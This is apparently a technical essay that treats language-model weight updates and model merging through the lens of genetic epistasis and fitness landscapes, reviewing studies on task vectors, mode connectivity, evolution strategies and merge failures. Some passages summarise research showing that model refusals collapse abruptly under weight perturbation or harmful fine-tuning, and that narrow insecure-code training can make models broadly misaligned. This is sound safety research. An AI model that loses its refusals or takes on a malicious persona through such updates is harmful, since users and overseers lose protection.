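Mutations arise without regard to their effects, whereas training selects an update for its effect. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the base model. This reduced toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while a random vector of the same size left the rate at 4.8%. Statistics on random mutations are therefore a poor guide to updates. A closer parallel would be mutations that breeders had selected separately in the same ancestor and then combined, because each task vector comes from fine-tuning the same base model separately.

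Dose is a more serious problem, because the same combination of task vectors can help or harm depending on the dose. When Porrello and colleagues added eight task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning to the smallest CLIP model at full dose, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 32.0%. With the best single dose for all eight, accuracy instead rose to 73.5%.

The best dose also depends on how the tasks are related. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to tell odd from even digits, with colours that could help or mislead. They added one task vector at full dose and varied the dose of the other. The best dose for performing both tasks was 1.4 when the tasks were unrelated, 0.2 when the colours had the same meaning in both, and 0.6 when they had opposite meanings.

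Researchers often choose the dose using validation data. If they choose it again for every combination, the same update has a different size in each model, and the scores don't belong to a single fitness landscape. The simplest remedy is to fix every dose in advance and treat the scaled update, such as 0.3 times a task vector, as the mutation.

A point mutation changes one letter of DNA, whereas a task vector can change every weight in the model. The epistasis formula still applies, since it needs only four scores, but the second-derivative approximation becomes less reliable because a large update may reach regions where H is quite different. This problem is probably less serious than one would expect from the number of changed weights. For a simplified one-layer Transformer, Li and colleagues prove that replacing a task vector with a low-rank approximation, or removing many of its small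 entries, preserves nearly all of its effect.

Finally, the experimenter decides where one update ends and the next begins, whereas positions in DNA exist before anyone studies them. Suppose that a and b from the two-weight example are the task vectors for two halves of a dataset. They add 4 and 3 points separately and 10 together, so their epistasis is 3. If the experimenter instead treats a + b as a single update, there is no epistasis to report. Estimates of epistasis in language models are therefore comparable only between studies that divide the training in similar ways.

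Mechanical networks, like language models, have no natural sites, so in *Epistatic pathways in evolvable mechanical networks* the mutations are the differences between two tuned networks. A developer could similarly compare two successive versions of a model and treat the datasets added between them as the mutations.

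## How rugged are the surroundings of a pretrained model?

An experimenter who fixes the dose of every update gets a discrete set of merged models, like the genotypes in a biological landscape. The weights between them also define models, so the loss or a behaviour score forms a continuous surface over weight space. The epistasis between small updates depends on the second derivatives of this surface near the base model. Most of the evidence about this region comes from research on training methods, which rarely measures side effects.

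### Straight lines between models

Take two trained models with weights θ_A and θ_B, and test the mixtures (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B as λ goes from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low along the whole line, the models are linearly mode connected. The usual measure is the loss barrier, which Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, write as

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½ (L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

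If both ends have a loss of 0.4 and the worst point between them has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is 0.5. The formula assumes the two ends have similar losses. With losses of 0.4 and 0.6, the barrier is at least 0.1 even if the loss changes linearly between them, because the maximum includes the worse end. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) gives an example in which the barrier is positive although some points between the two models have a lower loss than either.

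Models fine-tuned from one base can usually be joined by a low-loss line, and independently trained ones usually can't. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), two models can often be joined this way if they share the early part of their training, or if the units of one are rearranged to match the other. But in Kiss and colleagues' image classifiers, the loss barriers between the narrower networks stayed large even after rearranging.

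Some fine-tuned models are exceptions too. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), fine-tuning with a large learning rate, or on data where an irrelevant cue perfectly predicted the label, produced a barrier between the pretrained and fine-tuned models. The two models also responded differently to inputs with an altered cue.

The absence of a barrier doesn't show that updates add up. The midpoint of the line contains half of each update, whereas epistasis concerns the model with both updates at full dose. In the earlier example where the output is u + v and the correct output is 1, every point on the line between the two single-update models has an output of 1 and a loss of 0. The model with both full updates has a loss of 0.5. More generally, for two small updates a and b, the loss at the midpoint differs from the average of the two ends by about

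(2aᵀHb − aᵀHa − bᵀHb) / 8

The first term is the interaction. The other two are the curvature along each update, and if they are large, they can completely hide a harmful interaction.

### Fine-tuning with random noise

Evolution strategies (ES) train models without gradients. At each step, the program makes about 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and scores them all. It then moves the original weights by a weighted average of the noise vectors, with positive coefficients for copies that scored above average and negative coefficients for the rest. Qiu, Gan and colleagues were the first to fine-tune all the weights of billion-parameter language models this way (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, 2025). Their success is surprising because classical theory suggests that the number of copies should grow with the number of weights.

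Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that only a few directions in weight space have high curvature, and that their number doesn't grow with model size. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on three reasoning benchmarks, using 240 random perturbations for each setting. The expected improvement from the best of N perturbations levelled off when N reached about 30 to 40, regardless of model size.

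This is weaker support than it seems, because the best of N random draws shows diminishing returns for almost any distribution, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. Also, on a perfectly even slope, half of all random perturbations raise the score, however many weights there are. The result therefore shows that the total curvature is modest compared with the slope, but not that it is concentrated in a few directions, because Liang and colleagues did not measure the full Hessian. The number 30 isn't a fixed property of the surface either. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) got improvements with only two copies after they stopped normalising the scores.

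Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, measured how the surface changes during fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles and on an arithmetic game, saved the model every 100 steps, and tested 300 random perturbations at each of several sizes on 800 problems. Around the base model, larger perturbations spread the scores out more but hardly changed their average. After 100 steps, they clearly lowered the average. After 500 steps on Sudoku, perturbations of the size used in training scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed model. Training still worked, because differences between the perturbed models' scores indicated which directions lowered the score less.

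Fine-tuning had therefore moved the model from a slope to somewhere near a peak for that task. Dailey and colleagues' formulas also give a rough lower limit on the number of curved directions. If the perturbed copies score on average z standard deviations below the original, the curvature must be spread over the equivalent of at least 2z² equally curved directions. A gap of four standard deviations would mean at least 32 such directions. The formulas give no upper limit, so it remains plausible but unproven that few directions matter.

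Random perturbations have side effects too. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) randomly perturbed Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The proportion of perturbations that improved a task rose with model size, but those that helped most on one task often hurt others, which geneticists would call pleiotropy. Gan and Isola also ranked 500 perturbed models on each of seven tasks and found weaker correlations between the rankings for larger models. Measurement noise also lowers these correlations, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

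### How training shapes the surface

The loss surface around a model depends on how the model was trained. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, followed language models with 93 and 170 million parameters through pretraining. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian were high after the first update, then fell sharply, and the loss along a fixed random direction became flatter. Later, the batch size (the amount of text per training step) mattered most, with small batches leading to wider basins and large batches to deeper ones.

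The settings also affect whether two models can be merged. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, combine several of them into one number:

noise scale = learning rate / (batch size × (1 − momentum))

On an image classification task, averaging the weights of two models trained with a learning rate of 0.2 raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Models trained at 0.01 were about as accurate on their own, but averaging them raised accuracy by 0.2 points. More noise improved merging up to a point, then made it worse. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, had a similar effect in networks with normalisation layers, because it stops the effective learning rate from fading.

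Most of these experiments used image models, but a two-layer language model trained on children's stories showed the same trend for learning rate and weight decay. For task vectors from a pretrained CLIP model, a larger learning rate gave a flatter surface. Models trained with different amounts of noise were less compatible with each other. Two developers who fine-tune the same base on the same data could therefore find different epistasis if they use different learning rates.

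Adapter size and the choice of data also matter. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) examined the curvature in a small set of directions while adapters learned a language-understanding task. From the middle of training onwards, the loss curved upwards in all these directions with adapters of rank 64 to 256, but still curved slightly downwards in one or two of them with rank 4. In *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, a 70-million-parameter model was trained again on its pretraining data after fine-tuning. Curvature accounted for more of the resulting change in the fine-tuning loss when the fine-tuning mix had contained less pretraining data. If larger models behave the same way, additive forecasts should be less reliable after narrow fine-tuning.

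### Does a smooth loss mean similar behaviour?

Two models on a smooth line can have quite different side effects. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in sequence, once with ES and once with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. They then tested three mixtures of the two final models and found no substantial drop in accuracy on the four tasks. But the models had diverged on tests that were not part of the training:

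| Benchmark | Base model | After ES | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

The ES update was 94 times as long as the GRPO update, so the line between the two models is almost the same as the line from the ES model back to the base. It is therefore weak evidence about how the two updates would combine. It does show that accuracy on the trained tasks can change smoothly along the line between two models that differ by several points on other tasks.

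Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured refusals directly in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They moved the weights of four open chat models along random directions, in 20 steps per line, and tested each point on 80 harmful requests. Close to the original weights, the models kept refusing. Beyond a certain distance, refusals collapsed almost at once, although the models still wrote fluently and their performance on ordinary tasks declined only gradually. Peng and colleagues use the term "safety basin" for the region where a model keeps refusing.

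*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports flat basins with abrupt edges for refusals and also for mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The basins were wider in larger models. So the two studies disagree about whether ordinary abilities decline gradually or suddenly, which suggests the shape depends partly on the test.

A wide basin in random directions is also little reassurance about a particular fine-tuning update. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that if updates were random, they would almost never overlap much with a small set of safety-critical directions, and narrow fine-tuning would be harmless. Real fine-tuning is not always harmless. When Chen and colleagues moved a Qwen model along the direction of ten training steps on harmful data, refusals collapsed quickly while the other abilities stayed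 intact. *AsFT* (2025) likewise found that a model stays safe much farther along the direction of its alignment training than along harmful directions.

### Real jumps and thresholds

The abrupt loss of refusals could come from the scoring. Peng and colleagues made the models always choose the most probable next word, and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain keywords. If the log-odds of refusing a request fell evenly across four points on the line, from 3 to 1, −1 and −3, a model that samples its answers at random would refuse 95%, 73%, 27% and 5% of the time. A model that always gives the more probable answer would refuse at the first two points and comply at the last two. If all 80 requests have similar log-odds, their answers will switch at about the same distance, and the total number of refusals will drop abruptly. Answers to a varied set of mathematics problems would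 switch from right to wrong at different distances, so accuracy would decline gradually.

Chen and colleagues found that the curves became smooth when they used benchmarks based on the probabilities of answers, which suggests that scoring causes much of the abruptness. They still argue that the basins aren't merely a product of thresholds, because inside a basin the wording of an answer often changes while its conclusion stays correct. This shows that the conclusion is robust to changes in wording, but it doesn't rule out a threshold, because the conclusion could stay the same until its probability drops below that of an alternative.

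In a standard Transformer, the probability of an answer changes continuously with the weights, so it can't jump, though it can change steeply. An experimenter could measure how steeply by computing the log-odds of refusing each request at several weight settings, then adding more settings where the log-odds change fastest. A steep change matters for merging if it happens within the length of a typical update.

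### Training steps and adapter ranks

Training could also produce an abrupt change from one step to the next. Betley and colleagues tracked misalignment every ten steps, as described earlier. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) looked for a sudden change in a model's internal representations that would predict the onset of emergent misalignment, but found no reproducible one. The representations drifted back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The misalignment was also sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

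If the loss surface had several basins, some of them might combine low training loss with good behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach such basins by varying the learning schedule for one narrow dataset. They found no strong case of better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This is some evidence against there being several easily reached solutions with different side effects, though only for the schedules they tried.

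Adapter rank gives a clearer case of a side effect that doesn't follow the loss. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) repeated the insecure-code experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with 18 adapter ranks from 2 to 512 and three random seeds for each. As the rank increased, the loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily, but misalignment rose until a rank of about 50 and then fell. Cundy had predicted this shape on the theory that a very small adapter can't learn much, a large one can learn the coding task itself, and one in between can most easily lower the loss by amplifying an existing malicious persona.

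The evidence for the peak is fairly weak. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions. If each model had given 800 answers, sampling error alone would be about 0.5 percentage points. Cundy also had to store the weights at lower precision for ranks above 192, which may have affected the five highest ranks. High-rank models answered in code more often, and the filter for incoherent answers tended to remove those answers. Misalignment was still statistically significant at high ranks, which the theory doesn't predict if such adapters behave like unrestricted fine-tuning. The averages rise and fall gradually, with no jump. Each rank is also a separate training run, so the sweep doesn't trace a line through weight space.

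### Which measures of ruggedness carry over?

Peak counts don't carry over to continuous weights, because a point in weight space has no fixed set of neighbours. Dailey and colleagues plotted Sudoku accuracy along a random line and found jitter over distances much shorter than the perturbations used in training. One changed answer moves the score by 2 percentage points in a test of 50 problems, but only 0.125 in a test of 800. The number of peaks on such a line depends mainly on the number of test problems and how finely the experimenter samples the line.

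Scoring each model several times, as advised earlier, does not measure this jitter. These models always gave their most probable answer, so a repeated test gives exactly the same score. To estimate the jitter, an experimenter has to make tiny changes to the weights or use new questions.

A version of the roughness-to-slope ratio (r/s) can be calculated for random perturbations, but it depends on their size. In Dailey and colleagues' model, the spread of scores from the slope grows in proportion to the perturbation, the spread from curvature grows with its square, and the jitter stays constant. With invented numbers, in percentage points:

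| Perturbation size | Spread from slope | Spread from curvature | Jitter | Roughness / slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The roughness is the square root of the sum of the squares of curvature and jitter. The same surface looks rough at small and large distances and smoother in between. The model predicts that learning with ES is fastest at the size with the lowest ratio.

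Autocorrelation also depends on step size, as well as on direction. A semivariogram, a tool from geostatistics, at least makes the distance explicit. It plots half the average squared difference in score between pairs of points against the distance between them. The curve usually rises and then levels off. The distance at which it levels off, called the range, is short on a rugged surface. The curve's height at very small distances measures the jitter.

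Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, applied this method to prompts rather than weights. They measured the distance between prompts by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On a task about named entities in financial text, scores stayed correlated over roughly four times the distance they did on two more rugged tasks, one about financial formulas and one about operating apps. The best search method differed between the two rugged tasks, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that ruggedness alone doesn't predict which method will win. But the winning margins were 1 point or less on tests of 200 and 168 items, so this comparison is weak evidence.

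For weights, the main difficulty is choosing how to measure distance. Hoy and colleagues' two updates had similar effects on the trained tasks although one was 94 times as long as the other, so a range measured in weight distance means little unless the direction is fixed. A semivariogram along a particular task vector avoids this problem and would show how far a developer can change the vector's scale before the behaviour score becomes unpredictable.

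The original biological measures work unchanged for a set of updates at fixed doses. The experimenter can calculate the number of peaks, r/s, the correlation of effects γ and the share of open paths from the scores, as long as they report the doses with the result.

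## Do separately trained updates add up when their weights are combined?

Testing every combination of a few task vectors at fixed doses would give a complete fitness landscape. Ilharco and colleagues came close in 2022 by testing all 256 subsets of eight vectors. Later experiments on language models have covered fewer combinations, and they usually average the task vectors instead of adding each one at a fixed dose, so they are hard to interpret as evidence about epistasis.

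### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP separately on eight tasks, such as recognising cars, textures, traffic signs and handwritten digits. They expressed a merged model's accuracy on each task as a percentage of the accuracy of the model fine-tuned for that task alone. Models that combined two task vectors averaged 98.9% on their two tasks. The best model that combined all eight averaged 91.2%.

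Those figures are roughly what additive losses would produce. In a pair, each task has one partner and loses 1.1%. With eight vectors, each task has seven partners, so additive losses would total 7.7% and leave 92.3%. This is only a rough check, because Ilharco and colleagues set the doses using validation data, and merged models with different doses don't belong to a single landscape. They also found that average accuracy over all eight tasks rises with the number of vectors, but this is weak evidence of additivity because each new vector improves accuracy on its own task.

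Subtracting a task vector should remove an ability. In the largest CLIP model, average accuracy on the eight subtracted tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Random vectors of the same size also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, but average accuracy on the eight tasks only fell to 60.9%. So the large loss on the target tasks was specific to the task vectors, while the side effect on ImageNet was about the same as that of a random change of the same size.

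Ilharco and colleagues also tested a form of additivity in the weights themselves. They wanted a model that could judge whether Yelp reviews were positive, without using any labelled Yelp reviews. They had labelled Amazon reviews and unlabelled text from both sites, so they combined three task vectors:

τ(Yelp, labelled) ≈ τ(Amazon, labelled) + τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text)

This works exactly if switching from Amazon to Yelp changes the weights in the same way for both kinds of training. In six tests with T5 text models, the combined vector closed 20% to 79% of the gap between training on the other site's labels and training on the target site's own labels. Additivity was therefore a useful approximation, though Ilharco and colleagues improved the fit by choosing two of the doses separately.

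### TIES and conflicting signs

Two task vectors often change the same weight in opposite directions. TIES, a merging method from 2023, is designed to remove these conflicts. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) describes its three steps. TIES first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then chooses the direction on which the updates mostly agree and discards changes in the other direction. Finally, it averages the remaining changes.

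Suppose three updates change a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2. The plain average is +0.20. TIES drops the −0.2 and adds the other two to get 0.8. In the version Hitit and colleagues describe, it then divides by three, which gives +0.27.

A sign conflict between weights is different from sign epistasis. If one update raises a weight by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the merged model keeps the original weight. When the score depends linearly on that weight, the two effects might be +4 and −4, which add up to the merged model's change of zero, so the updates conflict without interacting. In the earlier two-weight example, the updates changed different weights, so their signs could not conflict, but their epistasis was 3.

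### Merging public checkpoints

Developers often want to reuse models that other people have fine-tuned for unrelated purposes. Hitit and colleagues tested this with four open language models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each they downloaded twelve public checkpoints (saved versions of the model after somebody's fine-tuning), covering subjects such as medicine, finance, mathematics and Japanese. They merged 15 random subsets of each size, then all twelve, and scored the results on 16 general benchmarks. Here are the averages over the four models, in percentage points relative to the base model:

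| Checkpoints merged | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average: change in accuracy | −1.11 | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.74 | +0.87 | +0.93 | +1.02 |
| Plain average: share above the base model | 25% | 49% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TIES: change in accuracy | −1.11 | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.18 | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.13 |

A typical checkpoint was slightly worse than its base model on these benchmarks, but averaging the weights of several checkpoints gave a model slightly better than the base. The gain is small but seems real, since it appeared in all four models. The 100% figures are weaker evidence than they look, because any two subsets of ten out of twelve checkpoints share at least eight.

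Hitit and colleagues also report that merged models beat the best single checkpoint for three of the four base models. That comparison can't be right as published, because for one Qwen model their table shows 75% of the individual checkpoints scoring above the "best" one.

The plain average, which they call Task Arithmetic, beat the more complex methods. TIES gained little, but they ran it at a tenth of the scale because it did worse at larger ones. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which combine the main directions of the updates, lost 2.4 and 5.4 points with all twelve checkpoints. Both also moved the weights much further from the base model. Iso-C replaces the strengths of an update's directions with their mean, which can't make the update longer, so the extra distance probably comes from adding the updates without dividing by their number. If so, the scores differ partly because the combined updates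 differ in size.

### Eight specialists tested on their own tasks

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, got much worse results. They fine-tuned language models on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, merged the eight specialists for each base model, and scored the merged model on every specialist's own task. With plain averaging, Qwen2.5-7B changed as follows:

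| Task | Question | Specialist | Merged model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | Is this review positive? | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| RTE | Does one text imply the other? | 89.9% | 88.1% |
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 86.1% | 82.5% |
| MNLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict the other? | 90.8% | 86.1% |
| QNLI | Does this sentence answer the question? | 95.3% | 88.3% |
| MRPC | Do these sentences mean the same? | 88.0% | 74.0% |
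| QQP | Are these two questions duplicates? | 88.0% | 63.2% |
| WNLI | Does this reading of a pronoun follow? | 78.9% | 19.7% |

The average loss relative to the specialists was 17%, or 9% without WNLI. Cao and colleagues call the severe cases merging collapse. The same tasks tended to collapse under all five merging methods, so the task mattered more than the method. However, DARE, which randomly drops most of each task vector and enlarges the rest, often did far worse than the other methods.

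Some of these scores suggest that the merged model gave nearly the same answer every time. On QQP, all five methods left Qwen2.5-7B at exactly 63.2%, which is the share of non-duplicates in the validation data. A modest shift towards "no" can produce this score if it moves most questions across the decision threshold, so the underlying ability may be largely intact. The 19.7% on WNLI needs a different explanation, because the task has only two answers and always giving either one would score well above that. The merged model must have got the task backwards or answered in a form that the scoring counted as wrong. Sampling error can't explain a fall of 59 points, even on a test with only 71 questions.

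The problem also appears outside GLUE. Cao and colleagues merged 25 random groups of eight Mistral-7B adapters from the public Lots-of-LoRAs collection. In two thirds of the groups, the merged model lost more than 30% of the specialist's score on at least one task. Only one group stayed within 10% of the specialist's score on every task.

These results are compatible with those of Hitit and colleagues, because the two studies compare merged models with different baselines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model scores 50% on a narrow task and 60% on general benchmarks, and that a specialist scores 90% and 58%. After the specialist is merged with seven others, the merged model scores 55% and 61%, so it has mostly returned to the base model's performance. Hitit and colleagues would report a gain of one point over the base model on general benchmarks. Cao and colleagues would report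 that the merged model had lost 39% of the specialist's score on the narrow task.

### Dilution or interaction?

Averaging n task vectors scales each one by 1/n. When Cao and colleagues merged eight specialists by plain averaging, each specialist's update was therefore scaled to one eighth. That alone could lower the specialist's score, even if the other seven updates had no effect. This dilution is the main obstacle to treating such losses as epistasis.

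To separate the two, an experimenter needs each update alone, at the same coefficient as in the merge. For eight updates that means building eight more models, with no further training. Suppose the results on one specialist's task are as follows (again invented):

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 50% |
| Own update at full dose (the specialist) | 80% |
| Own update at one eighth | 55% |
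| Each of the other seven at one eighth | 49% |
| All eight at one eighth | 40% |

The merged model scores 40 points below the specialist. Dilution accounts for 25 of these points, lowering the score from 80% to 55%. The other seven updates each lower it by one point on their own, so an additive model predicts 48%. The remaining 8 points are the sum of all interactions. The experimenter would still have to check whether this gap remains in log-odds, and would need to test the 28 pairs of updates at the same dose to find out how much of the interaction is pairwise.

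Hitit and colleagues' averages show why the extra models matter. Suppose that an update at dose d changes the score by Ld + Qd², so that L is the effect in proportion to the dose and Q is the curvature. Suppose also that two updates at full dose have an average epistasis of E. An average of n updates contains n single effects and n(n − 1)/2 pairs, all at dose 1/n, so it changes the score by

L + Q/n + E(n − 1)/(2n)

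With no interaction (E = 0), setting L = 1.21 and Q = −2.32 matches the measured changes for 1 and 12 checkpoints. The formula then predicts +0.05, +0.63, +0.82, +0.92 and +0.98 for the sizes in between, each within 0.13 points of the measurement. So the improvement from merging more checkpoints may come entirely from dilution. In that case, a typical update would help at a small dose but overshoot at full dose.

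But the data fit an average epistasis of +2 points equally well. With L = 0.21, Q = −1.32 and E = 2, the formula gives exactly the same prediction for every n as it does with zero average epistasis. The curve of accuracy against number of updates therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, however precisely anyone measures it. Testing each update alone at one twelfth of its full size could distinguish them, because the separate effects would add up to +1.02 points if average epistasis is zero and only +0.10 if it is +2.

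These single effects would average less than 0.1 points each, which is too small for ordinary benchmarks to detect. It would be more practical to merge two or four updates, or to compare the probabilities of answers instead of counting correct ones.

Hitit and colleagues explain the stability of averaged merges differently. They found that nearly all the task vectors were close to orthogonal, and argue that averaging cancels their incoherent directions. But orthogonal vectors don't cancel. Averaging twelve of equal length scales each one to a twelfth of its length, and the average is 29% as long as a single vector. The test results fit this dilution well. Multiplying the average of all twelve by anything from 0.1 to 1.9 hardly changed accuracy, while multiplying it by 10 caused a large drop. When they added the vectors without dividing, accuracy fell rapidly within the same 0.1 to 1.9 range.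 Multiplying the average by 10 scales each update by 0.83, so both tests show damage at similar scales.

### Can the updates predict a failed merge?

The second-derivative formula for epistasis requires knowing how the behaviour score curves near the base model. Several studies have looked for simpler warning signs of epistasis in the weights or in how the models process some test inputs.

Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of their Qwen2.5-3B specialists and correlated the losses with five measures. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, merged 190 pairs of CLIP models, fine-tuned on 20 image tasks, and fitted a weighted sum of 28 measures to the accuracy that the merged models retained. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, merged each of several hundred language-model adapters with random sets of others and recorded how often it still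 worked. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tried to predict which of 22 merges would fall far below the base model. Their conclusions differ:

| Possible predictor | Cao and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Rahamim and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign conflict between weights | No significant correlation | – | – | Lower in failed merges |
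| Cosine similarity of the updates | No significant correlation | Adds little | – | – |
| Size of the updates | – | – | Almost no correlation | Separates every failure |
| Distance between loss gradients | – | Strongest | – | – |
| Distance between internal representations | Significant for four of five methods | Useful in one of two models | – | – |
| Base model's prior knowledge | – | – | Strongest | – |

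Neither study that measured sign conflict found that it predicts failure, although TIES and similar methods are designed to remove it. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned sets of two to eight specialists with the same recipe. As they merged more specialists, the share of the updates' disagreement that came from opposite signs rose from 0.34 to 0.70, but every merged model scored within a point of the base model.

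### Representations and gradients

Cao and colleagues measured representation distance by running two specialists on the same inputs and comparing their last-layer activations. The specialists for WNLI and QQP were the furthest from the others, and the merged model did worst on those two tasks. With 28 pairs, the p-values of 0.001 to 0.006 correspond to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6. These pairs are weaker evidence than 28 independent pairs would be, because they come from only eight specialists, and WNLI alone appears in seven of them. The weight-based measures might also have reached significance in a larger sample.

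The paper supports the result with a theorem. If two specialists' representations of an input are far apart, no merged model can be close to both, because its representation must be at least half that distance from one of them. But the theorem also assumes linear mode connectivity, meaning that every mixture of the specialists keeps the same low training loss. A merged model whose performance collapses on the training tasks violates this assumption. The theorem also doesn't establish how much accuracy a merged model should lose for a given distance between the specialists.

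In a practical test, Cao and colleagues replaced an adapter that had lost about 71% of its score with one closer to the others in its group. The worst loss in the group fell to 18%, or 19% with a different replacement. This is a weak test, because removing the adapter that had already failed would probably have helped regardless of which measure guided the choice.

Zhou and colleagues found that the best predictor was the distance between the gradients of the two models' losses, measured on ten examples per task. It had the largest average weight across five merging methods and two sizes of CLIP, and leaving out all gradient measures weakened the predictions most. They describe the result as gradient alignment, but the direction of the gradients contributed little, since their cosine similarity had an average weight of only +2.0 (in thousandths), compared with −23.5 for their distance. The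 distance between two gradients grows with their length, so the measure may mainly detect models with large gradients.

Zhou and colleagues tested their formula on tasks they had left out of the fit, which is a stricter test than Cao and colleagues used. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging method and the model, so the formula explains between a fifth and half of the variance. The formula could help a developer choose which pairs to try first, but it is too imprecise to replace testing the merged model.

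### What the base model already knows

Rahamim and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-3.2-3B to correct single factual errors. The model already answered 1,107 of their 1,931 multiple-choice questions about people, places and works correctly. For each remaining question, they fine-tuned one adapter on a relevant Wikipedia page, which fixed 639 answers. They then merged each adapter with random sets of others, 50 at a time in the main experiment, and checked whether the merged model still answered that adapter's question correctly.

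Adapters survived most often when they were for questions the base model had nearly answered correctly. Among 81 adapters from Lots-of-LoRAs, those for tasks the base model already did well also survived best. In the factual experiment, the length of the update was only weakly correlated with survival (0.10).

Dilution would produce this pattern without any interaction. Suppose that an update raises the log-odds of the correct answer by 6 at full dose, and that a merge gives it a tenth of that dose. The resulting gain of 0.6 is enough to overtake the leading wrong answer if the correct one was 0.3 behind, but not if it was 3 behind. Rahamim and colleagues' proposed remedy also fits this explanation, because it raises the dose where it was too low. In a merge of four adapters, they gave more weight to the two tasks on which the base model was weak, and the merged model retained more of the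 fine-tuning gains on those tasks, with little or no loss on the others.

They also argue that mergeability depends mainly on the update itself rather than on its partners. In their test, adapters that had survived every random merge also survived being merged with adapters that usually fail. That result was likely from the start, because these adapters had already proved robust to random partners. Adapters that survive about half of their merges would be a better test, because the choice of partners could affect whether they survive.

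Zhou and colleagues disagree, and conclude that mergeability depends on both the partner and the merging method. Their evidence is stronger for the method. On average, two methods shared only 64.0% of their five most important predictors, and 79.3% of the predictors' weights had the same sign. Their 190 pairs could also be used to test the partner's role directly. One could give each of the 20 models a single number for how well it merges, predict each pair's accuracy from the sum of its two numbers, and measure how much variation remains beyond the noise. This is the additive model from genetics, with models in place of mutations, and the remaining variation would depend on the particular pair.

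### A score based on variance

Lee and colleagues studied more severe failures by merging a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, both derived from Qwen2.5-7B. On six benchmarks, the base model averaged 68.0%, the mathematics specialist 61.5% and the coding specialist 64.8%. Their standard merge, which applies about a quarter of each update, scored 49.5%. Applying about half of each update lowered the score to 28.8%, close to chance. Simple dilution can't explain these results, because weakening the updates moves the model back towards the better-scoring base model and should therefore raise the score.

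They propose to predict such failures from the variance of the task vectors. For each weight, they calculate how much the updates differ from their average. If two updates change a weight by +0.3 and −0.1, the average change is 0.1 and the variance is 0.04. If both change it by 0.3, the variance is zero. They then average the variance over the weights and calculate

score = c × √(average variance / K)

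where K is the number of updates and c is the factor by which they multiply the average update. A high score is supposed to mean that the merge adds a lot of random disturbance to the base model.

Seven of the 22 merges were destructive. The score was above the threshold for five of these and for none of the 15 harmless merges. Lee and colleagues set the threshold after nine merges and then made 14 predictions in advance, 12 of which were correct. This result is good but not outstanding, since predicting "harmless" every time would have been correct nine times. The score was above the threshold for three of the five destructive merges in this test.

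One of the two misses merged the coding specialist with a version of itself trained to follow instructions, and scored 39.3%. The other merged the mathematics specialist with a finance model, and scored 37.0%. The published statistics imply that disagreement made up at most 2% of the squared size of the updates in either merge. Each merged model therefore contained roughly one large update at half strength and almost nothing that could conflict with it, yet it still lost about 30 points.

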